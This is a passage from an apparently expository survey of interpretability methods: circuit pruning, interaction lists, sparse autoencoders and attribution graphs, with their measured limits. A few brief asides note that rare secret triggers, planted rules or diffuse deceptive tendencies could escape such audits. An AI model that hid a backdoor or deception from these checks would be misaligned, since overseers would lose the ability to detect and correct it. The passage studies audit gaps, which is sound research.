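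**Pruning can find a circuit for a task the model doesn't do.** In the original task, the model continues a sentence like "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". Drori replaced the correct answers with nonsensical ones, "is" for male names and "when" for female names. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. The circuit for the original task had about 10 nodes at a similar loss.

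Ablating nodes can create an effect that the full model doesn't have, because nodes in the full model may cancel each other out. Suppose one node makes "when" more likely after female names and another makes it less likely by the same amount. The full model shows no effect, but a search that keeps the first node and ablates the second leaves a model that favors "when" after female names.

**The circuit for the pronoun task can leave out attention that the model relies on.** In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit contains none of that head's queries or keys, so in the circuit the head attends to all tokens equally. The circuit still works because the remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words.

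**A node can play different roles in a pruned circuit and the full model.** One node in a pruned circuit responds to whether a sentence is a question, and the circuit uses it to choose the punctuation. In the full model, that node's activation at the end of a sentence doesn't indicate whether the sentence is a question. Drori found similar changes in two nodes that appeared to track gender.

**A pruned circuit can fail on inputs that the full model handles.** Drori used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. The two people had opposite genders in every sentence used for pruning, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. These rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. One full model was right on 81% of such sentences, so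 it can't have been relying on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those produced circuits that used only the second rule and gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences.

A difference in method may explain some of this. Drori fixed ablated nodes at zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, and later suggested that mean ablation might have been more faithful. But even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes with mean ablation. A commenter on the post, however, reported that mean ablation generally gave smaller circuits in their own experiments.

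Layer normalization is another possible cause. Pruning shrinks the activations, and the final normalization step scales them back up, so a few nodes can have as much influence as many did before. When Drori kept the scaling factors from the full model, the circuits became much larger. They generalized better to same-gender sentences in one model but worse in another, so keeping those factors doesn't fully solve the problem.

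Gao and colleagues' own tests provide a partial answer. When they ablated a circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the task fell sharply. This shows that the nodes matter to the full model, but not that they play the same role there as in the circuit. The bracket predictions are better evidence, because long lists caused the unpruned model to make the errors predicted from the circuit. Drori's results don't undermine these predictions, which concern only one circuit.

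Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing. To pass, a circuit must perform just as well when any node outside it takes any value that node had during training, which is harder than performing well when every such node is fixed at its average. Two activations with the same supposed meaning must also be interchangeable.

Another remedy is to let an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to ablate, so that a circuit can't depend on removing just the right ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies a similar idea to the weights of a dense model with 67 million parameters. Its adversarial ablations were important for identifying which parts affected the output, and its authors think this casts doubt on most other methods of finding subnetworks. Drori concludes more narrowly that the pruning algorithm is flawed but sparse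 training may still be worthwhile.

### How much of the model the circuits cover

Gao and colleagues listed circuits for 20 tasks and explained three of them. They hope researchers will eventually be able to trace circuits by following edges from nodes they already understand, without choosing a task first. This looks feasible for the string-closing circuit, because its four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network and the circuit uses nine of them. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 such edges, and the parts that the simplified description leaves out add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think that circuit would be difficult to trace without task data.

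Even the sparsest models have 0.9 million nonzero weights, too many to inspect one by one. The models also contain a dense table that adjusts each prediction based only on the latest token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. Each entry is easy to interpret, but the table has more entries than several of the models have nonzero weights.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, came closer to describing a whole model. They sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers, set each to zero, and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

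For a rule to pass, keeping the weight only where the rule applied had to prevent at least 75% of the damage caused by removing the weight everywhere. Keeping it only where the rule didn't apply could prevent at most 25% of that damage. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of all tokens and work on text that wasn't used to write it.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
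| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 0.4% |

The rates were higher for weights with large effects, about a quarter of which had reliable rules in the sparse models. The method could only express rules about nearby tokens, so it would miss a weight that depends on meaning or on something much earlier in the text. Stronger language models also found more rules. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that most of a sparse model's parameters have an explanation, but this includes the parameters that are zero and have no effect. About 85% of the sampled weights that do have an effect had no reliable rule in the better model. The reliable rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes, so even a full set of them couldn't reproduce the model's output.

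## Interactions measured in trained image and language models

Measuring interactions requires only a network's outputs on masked inputs, so analysts can do it in ordinary dense networks without retraining them or tracing their connections. Zhang and colleagues measured interactions in models with up to 14 billion parameters, about a thousand times the number of nonzero weights in the largest of the sparse transformers.

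### Ten parts at a time

The experiments covered four image classifiers, tested on 1,000 photographs, and language models from three families (Qwen2.5, Phi-4 and the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1), tested on 100 sentences. They also included PointNet, which classifies 3D objects stored as clouds of points, tested on 100 motorbikes.

| Input | Parts | What masking does |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | the 10 most active of 25 blocks | replaces the block's values in an early layer with baseline values |
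| Sentence | 10 words or phrases picked by hand | replaces the word's vector with a baseline vector |
| Motorbike | 9 labelled parts, such as the seat | moves the part's points to the centre of the object |

Ten parts give 2^11 possible AND and OR interaction strengths. The average number of salient interactions ranged from 10.2 to 79.1, depending on the model. The threshold for salience was the 2% error allowance described earlier. The counts stayed fairly stable across model sizes.

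Zhang and colleagues then kept the 100 strongest interactions, somewhat more than the average number of salient ones. They added these to a constant and compared the total with the network's real output on every masked version. The average R², the share of the variation in outputs that the list accounts for, was 0.997.

An R² of 0.997 allows a large error on a single version of an input. If an input has 1,024 versions, the squared errors can add up to 0.003 × 1,024, or about three times the variance. If all of that error fell on one version, the list would be wrong there by about 1.75 standard deviations. That version could be the unmasked prompt, the only one a user would type.

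### How often the assumptions hold

Ren and colleagues tested the assumptions of the 2023 theorem on three language models, using ten words from each of 1,000 sentences. The table shows how often the average output rose steadily as more words were unmasked (monotonicity) and how many of the 1,024 possible AND interactions were salient.

| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that satisfy monotonicity | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
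| Salient interactions in those sentences | 29.1 | 50.7 | 30.2 |
| Salient interactions in the other sentences | 42.7 | 79.7 | 65.9 |
| Salient interactions, all sentences | 28.7 | 50.5 | 30.1 |
| Theoretical bound | 197.8 | 293.2 | 184.2 |

The overall averages come from a separate comparison with the bound, so they don't exactly match the rows above them. A small network trained on a table of data about TV news had 54.4 salient interactions, and the bound was 229.1.

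Sentences that break the monotonicity assumption have lists about one and a half to two times as long as those that satisfy it, but the lists are still short. Monotonicity therefore can't fully explain the sparsity.

Ren and colleagues tested the order limit less strictly, because they set it at nine for ten-word inputs. They also plotted interaction strength by order and found that high-order interactions were usually close to zero, which is better evidence than the comparison with the bound.

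The counts vary widely around these averages. For OPT-1.3B, the standard deviation was 52 and the mean was 29, so some sentences must have much longer lists. An interaction counted as salient if it was at least 5% as strong as the strongest one on the same input. One very strong interaction therefore raises the threshold and shortens the list. Zhang and colleagues based their threshold on the range of the output instead, so the counts from the two studies aren't directly comparable.

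The most important measurement for the 2026 theorem is how much positive and negative effects cancel. The ratio η, which measures this cancellation, was above 0.1 for about 97% of language inputs and 87% of images. For the remaining images, cancellation makes the bound more than ten times as large as it would be otherwise.

### Do the same entries recur?

If the same interactions appeared on many inputs, analysts could combine local lists into something closer to a global one. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 50 photographs of faces with eyeglasses from the CelebA dataset, each divided by hand into nine parts such as the nose and the left eye. A dictionary of the 100 interactions that were most often salient contained, on average, 83.0% of the salient interactions in a face. A similar dictionary for motorbikes from the ShapeNet dataset contained 68.7%.

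Nine parts allow about a thousand interactions, so a dictionary chosen at random would cover only about 10%. But by their description, Zhang and colleagues measured coverage on the same images they used to build the dictionary. The dictionary also lists only which parts interact, not how strongly, so an analyst would have to measure the strengths again for each new image to predict an output. Faces are also an easy case because they share parts, such as a nose, that can be matched across images. It is less clear what could be matched across arbitrary text, where the fourth phrase of one prompt has nothing to do with the fourth phrase of another.

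Zhang and colleagues also compared the language model Qwen2.5-7B with an 8-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model, and Phi-4 with a 14-billion-parameter one. They counted an AND interaction as shared if it was salient in both models and had the same sign. They report a high degree of sharing, greatest for interactions of one or two parts. They draw no strong conclusions about interactions of eight to ten parts because there were so few.

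The comparison favours agreement in two ways. First, the models had to predict the same next word, which Zhang and colleagues chose because both models ranked it first. Second, the method fits both models at once and adds a penalty that is smaller when their strengths fall on the same interactions, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in an appendix to *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* Suppose each model has one interaction of strength 2. The total penalty is 6 if both interactions involve the same words and have the same sign, and 8 if they involve different words. The models are fitted together because the lists are otherwise too sensitive to how each output is divided between AND and OR effects. Joint fitting is reasonable for finding interactions the models share, but it makes the overlap a poor measure of how similar the models are.

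Even with this method, Zhang and colleagues found limited overlap between two image classifiers of the same design that they trained on separate halves of a dataset. The classifiers shared over 70% of the strength of single-part effects but only 33% of the strength of effects that involve six parts. Across effects involving any number of parts, they shared 43% of the positive strength and 32% of the negative.

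Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, measured overlap more simply. They studied distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher, and compared the strongest 10% of AND interactions in each. Before distillation, the student shared 20% to 22% of these with its teacher, where chance would give 10%. Afterward it shared 21% to 32%, depending on the models and the method. LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B shared only about a fifth before distillation, although they belong to the same family. The measures differ in several ways, so this doesn't refute the higher sharing that Zhang and colleagues report, but it suggests that the joint fit matters.

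Across twelve image and language models, Li and colleagues found that nearly all the interactions shared with a reference model had order three or less. They think the higher-order ones resemble noise, and a pruning experiment seems to support this. As they pruned more of two image classifiers, the high-order interactions disappeared first, and accuracy hardly changed until the low-order ones began to disappear too.

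Part of this result may reflect noise, which the formula magnifies at high orders. Whether two models share an interaction is also a bad test of its importance for a safety audit, because a secret rule planted in one model would be missing from the reference model and would count as noise.

### How much the method contributes

Before running the network, the analyst chooses which parts of the input can be masked, and this limits which interactions the list can include. In a 200-word prompt, ten words become parts and the other 190 stay visible in every masked version, so the list can't include interactions involving those 190. In the photographs, 15 of the 25 blocks are never masked. Grouping words into phrases removes more interactions. If an analyst treats "green hand" (an expression for a beginner) as one part, the interaction between the two words is listed as an effect of that single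 part.

Ten parts give 2,046 adjustable strengths, leaving out the empty set, but only 1,024 outputs to match. Infinitely many lists therefore match the outputs perfectly, and the fitting method favours short ones. Being able to choose among lists can't make random outputs look sparse, but it does mean that the count depends on both the network and the fitting method.

The results of Wang and colleagues show how much the measurement method may matter. They used only AND interactions and scored the model's probability of producing a whole reference answer. On an example input, interaction strengths had a "relatively flat and uniform distribution" in models that had not been distilled, while most were near zero in distilled models. Ordinary fine-tuning didn't produce the same concentration. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that sparse interactions appear in well-trained networks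 generally. The researchers accept the framework, and one of them, Wen Shen, was also an author of the 2023 proof.

The list depends on the baseline. One example is a function that multiplies two numbers, evaluated at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of 0, the output is 1 when neither number is masked and 0 otherwise, so the list has one AND interaction of strength 1. With a baseline of 0.5, the output is 0.25 when both numbers are masked, 0.5 when one is, and 1 when neither is, so the list has three entries of strength 0.25: one for each number and one for the pair.

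No replacement for a removed word is neutral for a language model. A learned baseline vector, a mask token and a token for unknown words all produce text unlike normal writing, and studies differ in which they use. A measured interaction may therefore partly reflect how the model reacts to altered text.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 open models on multiple-choice questions. The questions and options stayed the same, and only details of the surrounding template changed, such as "Answers" becoming "ANSWERS". When this changed the model's answer, about half of the salient interactions switched sign, and fewer than 7% kept both their sign and roughly their strength. Even when the answer stayed the same, most salient interactions switched sign or changed in strength by more than a factor of two.

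The overall instability score runs from 0 to 2. The most stable model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 1.27. An interaction whose strength changed by a factor of about 4.5 would get the same score. Low-order interactions were the most stable. Larger models were generally more stable than smaller ones in the same series, and models fine-tuned to follow instructions were generally more stable than those without that tuning.

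Qin and colleagues conclude that the models' internal logic is less stable than their answers. The measurement could also cause the instability, since a small change in the outputs can alter both the high-order interactions and the split between AND and OR. Either way, a list made with one template can't safely be used with another, even if a person would consider the two prompts identical.

Shuffling the outputs is one way to separate the network's contribution to a short list from the method's. The shuffle randomly exchanges a prompt's 1,024 outputs among masked versions with the same number of visible words. The average output for each number of visible words stays the same, so the shuffled table meets the conditions of the 2026 theorem exactly as well as the original, but the outputs no longer depend systematically on which words are visible. If the same fit still gave a list about as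 short, we could learn little about the words from the original list.

The shuffled tables would probably need many more entries, because their outputs no longer follow any rule about particular words. Their R² might still be high if the output depends mainly on how many words are visible. Reporting the R² of the ten single-part effects alone would also be useful, as would running the fit on networks with random weights. A third useful test would be to fit the list to 900 of the masked versions and predict the other 124, because the reported R² is calculated on the same outputs used to fit the list.

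### From ten parts to a thousand

In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley and Santa Barbara, extended the approach to much longer inputs, of up to about 1,000 words, sentences or image patches, without trying every combination. They look for products in the Fourier expansion, assuming that only a few matter and that each involves few inputs. They had previously tried to find AND interactions directly, but noise in the outputs grew too large. AND interactions are easy to calculate from the Fourier list afterwards.

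SPEX sorts products into buckets, like the Kushilevitz–Mansour search, but it chooses all its masks in advance, so the model can process them in parallel:

1. Choose eight random groups of inputs and combine them in every possible way to get 256 masks. From the model's 256 outputs, calculate 256 bucket totals, each the sum of many Fourier coefficients. If few coefficients are large, many buckets contain just one large one.
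2. To identify it, run the masks again with certain inputs flipped, so that visible ones are masked and masked ones restored. This reverses the sign of every product that contains an odd number of the flipped inputs. If a bucket's total goes from 0.8 to −0.8, its large product must be one of those.
3. Repeat with other sets of flips. Kang and colleagues take these from an error-correcting code, a tool for sending messages over noisy channels. About 5 × log n sets are enough to identify a product of up to five inputs. A product of three inputs leaves room for two wrong answers.
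4. Do all this with three independent choices of groups. Subtract each product found from its bucket in all three, which may leave another bucket with only one large product, and continue until no more turn up.

This takes about 20,000 runs of the model for 100 inputs and about 30,000 for 1,000 inputs, because the number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

Kang and colleagues tested the lists on 10,000 random masks per input. For long inputs, the lists predicted the model's outputs up to 20% better than methods that score each part of the input separately. For one question about several Wikipedia articles totaling 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

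Kang and colleagues also used SPEX on a puzzle that GPT-4o mini usually got wrong, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. SPEX found a four-way interaction among both uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever" that pushed the model towards the wrong answer. They suggest that the model was overfitted to the original problem. Scores for single words would have shown that "trolley" mattered, but not that it mattered in combination with "pulling" and "lever".

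Twenty thousand runs is a lot for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reach similar accuracy with about a tenth as many. They run the model on randomly masked inputs and train boosted trees to predict its outputs. Boosted trees are a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. They then calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keep the largest. On film reviews of 256 to 512 words and on image captions, about 200 coefficients predicted the outputs as well as the complete set did.

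This works because the interactions tend to be hierarchical. If a product of three words is among the strongest, the pairs inside it usually are too. In samples from two tasks, over 80% of these smaller products were also on the list. A tree finds such interactions easily because it can split on one word and then on another. AND rules always have this structure, since the Fourier expansion of an AND contains every smaller product of the same words. A rule that depends on whether exactly one of two words is present lacks this structure. Neither word has any effect on average, so splitting on either one alone doesn't improve the tree's predictions. In simulations, Butler and colleagues confirmed that boosted trees do worse on functions that are sparse but not hierarchical.

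Butler and colleagues also treated attention heads as the inputs. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they switched off heads in three layers at a time and measured the model's accuracy on history questions. They used the interactions to help choose which heads to remove, and the resulting models were more accurate than those produced by scoring each head separately or taking the best of 5,000 random choices. Interactions within a layer accounted for more of the effect in deeper layers. The method can therefore describe a network's components, but only for the questions used.

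These results are better evidence for sparsity than the high R² on ten parts. A different group produced the lists with a different fitting method, and the lists predict outputs on masks that weren't used in the fitting. But the lists aren't guaranteed to be complete. Kang and colleagues leave the theory of SPEX for future work, and the sparse Fourier method they adapted failed on every problem they tried until they modified it.

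Accuracy on random masks is also a narrow test for long inputs. A random mask of a 1,000-word text nearly always leaves between 450 and 550 words visible. A rule that needs 20 particular words to be visible would apply to about one mask in a million. As with the secret password, the list could omit that rule and still pass the test, even if the rule determined the model's answer to the full text.

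## Feature dictionaries and what they leave out

Interactions relate a model's output to the words in a prompt, but they don't describe what happens inside the model. Feature dictionaries are the main attempt to list what happens there. Even in superposition, each feature should have its own direction. Sparse autoencoders try to recover these directions from many examples, which might work if only a few features are active at once.

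### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be the activations at one point in a language model as it processes a token. The autoencoder converts x into a much longer list of numbers, f, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training sets the weights W and the constants b. The function σ is ReLU or something similar, so no number in f is negative and most are zero. Each number in f is the strength of one dictionary entry, and the matching column of W_dec is that entry's direction. So the rebuilt activation x̂ is a weighted sum of a few directions plus a constant.

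The simplest version keeps every direction at length 1 and minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term measures the error in rebuilding x. The second penalises active entries, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without it, many dictionaries would do equally well in training, because with more entries than dimensions there are many ways to build the same x. Suppose a dictionary in two dimensions has the entries (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (0.6, 0.8) can be built from 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second, with a penalty of 1.4λ. The third entry alone gives the same activation with a penalty of only λ, so training favours it.

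Newer types limit activity in other ways. TopK autoencoders keep only the k strongest entries for each token, while JumpReLU autoencoders switch off any entry that falls below its own threshold. After training, a person or a language model reads passages in which an entry is active and gives the entry a label, such as "legal terms".

A dictionary can list all of a model's features only if every feature is a direction, few features are active at once, and the set of features is fixed and finite. The first condition has exceptions. In GPT-2 small, the representations of weekday names form a circle, like the numbers in the modular-addition networks, and a single direction can't represent a circle because it spans two dimensions.

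### Missing features

In 2023, Anthropic researchers trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 entries on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. When they announced the results in *Towards Monosemanticity*, they wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science". The following year they trained a dictionary of 34 million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could still state facts for which they found no matching entry, and they thought there might be orders of magnitude more features to find. Whether a dictionary had an entry for a chemical element or city depended predictably on how often that element or city appeared in text.

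A dictionary can miss most features even when it has enough entries for all of them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. Each dictionary had exactly 3,200 entries, so all the assumptions held. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four types explained 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

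When all the features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them and the others found almost none. TopK's success also depends on choosing k well, and nobody knows the right k for a real model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes another artificial test in which TopK's recovery rate fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when k rose from 20 to 50.

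The bias towards frequent features is a serious problem for anyone who wants a complete list. A feature that responds to a secret trigger would almost never be active in ordinary text, so leaving it out would hardly affect the average error.

### The error that remains

Dictionaries of real models also leave part of each activation unexplained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries, on the same layer of GPT-2 small. The mean squared error fell from 2.72 for the smallest to 1.14 for the largest, but the last doubling in size lowered it only from 1.21 to 1.14.

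In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that much of the remaining error has structure. They studied dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models and tried to predict the error x − x̂ from x with a linear formula, which would have failed if the error were noise unrelated to x. The formula explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary, and typically about half. A similar formula explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's size. Larger dictionaries mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

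The predictable part shrinks as dictionaries grow, which suggests that it contains features the dictionaries haven't learned yet. Engels and colleagues call the other part nonlinear error. In dictionaries with about the same number of active entries, it stayed roughly constant in the middle layers and fell somewhat in other layers as dictionary size increased. When they trained a new autoencoder on each part, the one for nonlinear error left more variance unexplained (59% against 54%) and its entries were slightly harder to interpret.

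Replacing x with x̂ makes the model's predictions worse, and each part of the error contributes roughly in proportion to its size. If nonlinear error stays constant at larger dictionary sizes too, which Engels and colleagues assume but can't yet show, no dictionary of this kind will be complete, however large.

### Splitting and absorption

Adding entries to a dictionary also changes the existing ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for entries that track the first letter of a word. In one dictionary, the feature "starts with L" had split into separate entries for capital L and lower-case l. This does little harm, since an analyst can find both and combine them.

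Absorption is harder to notice. Another dictionary had an entry that was active on most words starting with S, but not on "short". The model could still spell "short" because a separate entry for that word contained a small part of the "starts with S" direction. When Chanin and colleagues switched off the "short" entry, the model's preference for the letter S dropped sharply. Switching it off had almost no effect if they removed the "starts with S" part from it beforehand.

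This follows from the penalty on active entries. Because "short" always starts with S, using one entry that combines both properties incurs a smaller penalty than using two, just as the single entry (0.6, 0.8) incurred a smaller penalty than the pair. Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss when one feature always accompanies another. They also found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found it more often in dictionaries that were larger or had fewer active entries.

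The model may therefore still be representing deception when an entry labelled "deception" is off. A more specific entry may have absorbed that case, and an analyst can't tell from the label that the case is excluded.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary provides canonical units, their term for a unique, complete set of features that can't be broken down further. They first moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. An entry that reduced the smaller dictionary's error carried information that dictionary lacked. Of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in a dictionary half the size, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

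Larger dictionaries have the opposite problem, because they can give combinations of features their own entries. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and one for each shape, uses two of them for a blue square. A dictionary with nine entries can have one for each combination, so it uses only one. The penalty on active entries favours the larger dictionary, even though the model itself uses only six features.

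To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 entries from a GPT-2 dictionary. It rewrote the entry for Albert Einstein as a sum of directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only labels like these, GPT-4o mini picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time. But the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Some of the unexplained variance may be specific to Einstein, so the model could still have a separate Einstein feature.

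Like the explanations of the small XOR network, a dictionary doesn't have to be unique to support claims about a model's outputs. Neither small nor large dictionaries reproduce the model exactly, which is a larger problem than non-uniqueness.

### High scores on random networks

Researchers often judge a dictionary by how interpretable its entries are. A language model reads passages in which an entry is active and writes a description, and a test then measures how well the description identifies the words that activate the entry. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to Pythia models, a family of open language models, and to copies with random weights. The scores were often similar, particularly for the larger models.

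The random copies had learned nothing, but their activations still carried information about the input word, so an autoencoder could find an entry that responded to a single word and was easy to describe. In the trained models, but not in the random copies, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features. The scores don't capture this difference, so a high score doesn't show that an entry reflects anything the model learned.

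Korznikov and colleagues ran the reverse test, keeping the language model intact and making part of the autoencoder random. In one version, each direction had to stay close to its random starting point. These restricted autoencoders scored about as well as ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on targeted edits to the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). However, the restriction was loose. It required a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with the starting point, where 1 means identical, and in a space with thousands of dimensions a direction can meet that requirement and still have a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature.

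### Attribution graphs

A dictionary lists features but doesn't show how the model computes one from another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that a typical dictionary feature combines very many neurons, each with its own non-linear function, which makes features hard to trace through an MLP layer. A transcoder avoids this problem by predicting the layer's output from its input using a few active entries, so an analyst can substitute it for the layer.

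Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe Anthropic's version, the cross-layer transcoder, in which an entry can contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and every later one. If a(k) holds the strengths of the entries at layer k, the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) · a(k), summed over layers k from 1 to ℓ.

Replacing all the MLP layers in this way gives a replacement model. With 10 million entries, the replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out easy cases, in which the original was more than 80% confident.

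To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues keep the original model's attention patterns and normalization factors fixed, and add back whatever the transcoder failed to predict. The result matches the original exactly on that prompt. As with the interaction lists, the method guarantees this match, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is complete.

An attribution graph shows how the active entries, the input tokens and the error terms affect one another and the output. On the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final digit of 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, which fits this account because 9 + 9 ends in 8. But when they suppressed the features for the 9 in 59, the answer was 91, and by the same reasoning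 it should have been 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2.

The researchers could also plot each addition feature's activity on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, a check that is impossible for most features. The plots showed that several labels they had based on ordinary text were wrong. For example, they had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it responded only to pairs of numbers ending in 6 and 9. Mistakes like this are probably more common for features such as refusal, where nobody can go through every case.

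The error terms show how much a graph leaves out. In one example, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the input tokens, and the rest came from error terms. The share from error terms can be much larger for unusual inputs. Ameisen and colleagues tried a malware request written with scrambled spelling and random capitals, which the model refused. Almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was error, so they couldn't tell what had prompted the refusal.

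The graphs also don't explain why the model attends to one token rather than another. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows the model copying the letter B from the correct option but not how it recognized that option as correct. In a companion paper, the Anthropic team estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues later reported that researchers from five organizations had replicated and extended the method.

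Each graph is a local explanation of one prompt. The transcoder also has connection weights that are the same for every prompt, which could in principle form a global list. But when there are millions of entries, large weights often connect features that are never active together, and these weights have no effect. Ameisen and colleagues filter them out using data on which features are active together in ordinary text. This makes the remaining connections easier to read, but it could remove a connection that matters only on a very unusual prompt. It can also hide cases where one feature consistently keeps another from becoming active.

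### The strong feature hypothesis

Critics of the plan to list every feature call the assumption behind it the strong feature hypothesis. It holds that everything a model represents is a direction with a clear meaning, so a long enough list of directions would describe the whole model. The weak version holds that only some of what a model represents takes this form. Finding millions of interpretable directions supports the weak version but can't establish the strong one, because the method can't find anything the model represents in another way.

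Critics mainly object that a model can act on something it doesn't represent explicitly. A model that screens loan applications by combining rent, income and commuting time might reject nearly everyone from one district even though no part of it represents the district. Similarly, a language model might behave deceptively because of many small tendencies, none of which anyone would label "deception". Someone going through a list of its features would then find nothing wrong.

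The critics also doubt that every feature makes sense by itself. A program may need a counter to track how many times it has repeated a step, but the counter doesn't correspond to anything in the input or output, and someone who saw only its values would struggle to say what it was for. And they doubt that adding entries always improves understanding. In the extreme case, a dictionary with a separate entry for every activation in its training data would reconstruct them all perfectly without explaining any of them.

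One reply is that the list should include connections as well as features. The loan model's bias would then show up in how it combines rent, income and commuting time, if someone worked out their joint effect. Attribution graphs already record some of these connections. This reply seems to me the best answer to the main objection, but accepting it means giving up the hope of judging a model safe by reading the names of its features. The list of connections would also have to be complete, and so far it isn't.

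There is also some direct evidence that activations are largely sums of directions. If x is a sum of nearly perpendicular directions, a linear formula should predict its squared length, and Engels and colleagues found one that did so almost perfectly. The same test worked noticeably less well for nonlinear error, so this evidence supports the hypothesis for most of the activation but not for the part that dictionaries capture least well.

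A more modest reply is that dictionaries can be useful even if the strong hypothesis is false. Finding an example of worrying behaviour requires only one relevant feature to be explicit, although showing that a model has no such behaviour requires all of them to be.

### Dictionary methods in late 2026

Researchers still use feature dictionaries widely, and some now state the limits of what the dictionaries can show. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses them to study how Gemma, Qwen and Llama models settle on a language to write in. It notes that editing dictionary features can't reveal anything about the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

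Newer designs are meant to fix particular faults. Some arrange entries in levels, so that a general feature and its special cases can coexist, and others look for curved shapes or multi-dimensional spaces as well as single directions. Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that researchers should test separately whether a dictionary recovers the right features, whether people can interpret them, whether the model uses them, and whether they are useful. Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing another. For example, an edit can change a model's answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

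Simpler methods sometimes work better than feature dictionaries. In one comparison in the survey, researchers tried to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answer in a chosen language. Shifting its activations by the average difference between languages scored 84.5, while a similar method using dictionary features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so the dictionary may not explain the whole gap. Whether sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines remains an open question. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites both a critical case study of them and a 2026 paper arguing that they can. Other researchers, including Arora and colleagues, have returned to individual neurons.

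## How few neurons a single prediction needs

A language model's neurons form a finite list. Unlike a feature dictionary, this list has no reconstruction error, because neurons are actual parts of the model. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in all. That is too many to study one by one, but the list might still be usable if each prediction depended on few neurons and each of those had a clear meaning. In 2026, several groups reported evidence that both conditions hold.

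Neurons in current language models are a little more complicated than the ReLU neurons described earlier. Each one calculates two weighted sums of its input, a gate g and a value u, and its activation is

a = SiLU(g) · u,

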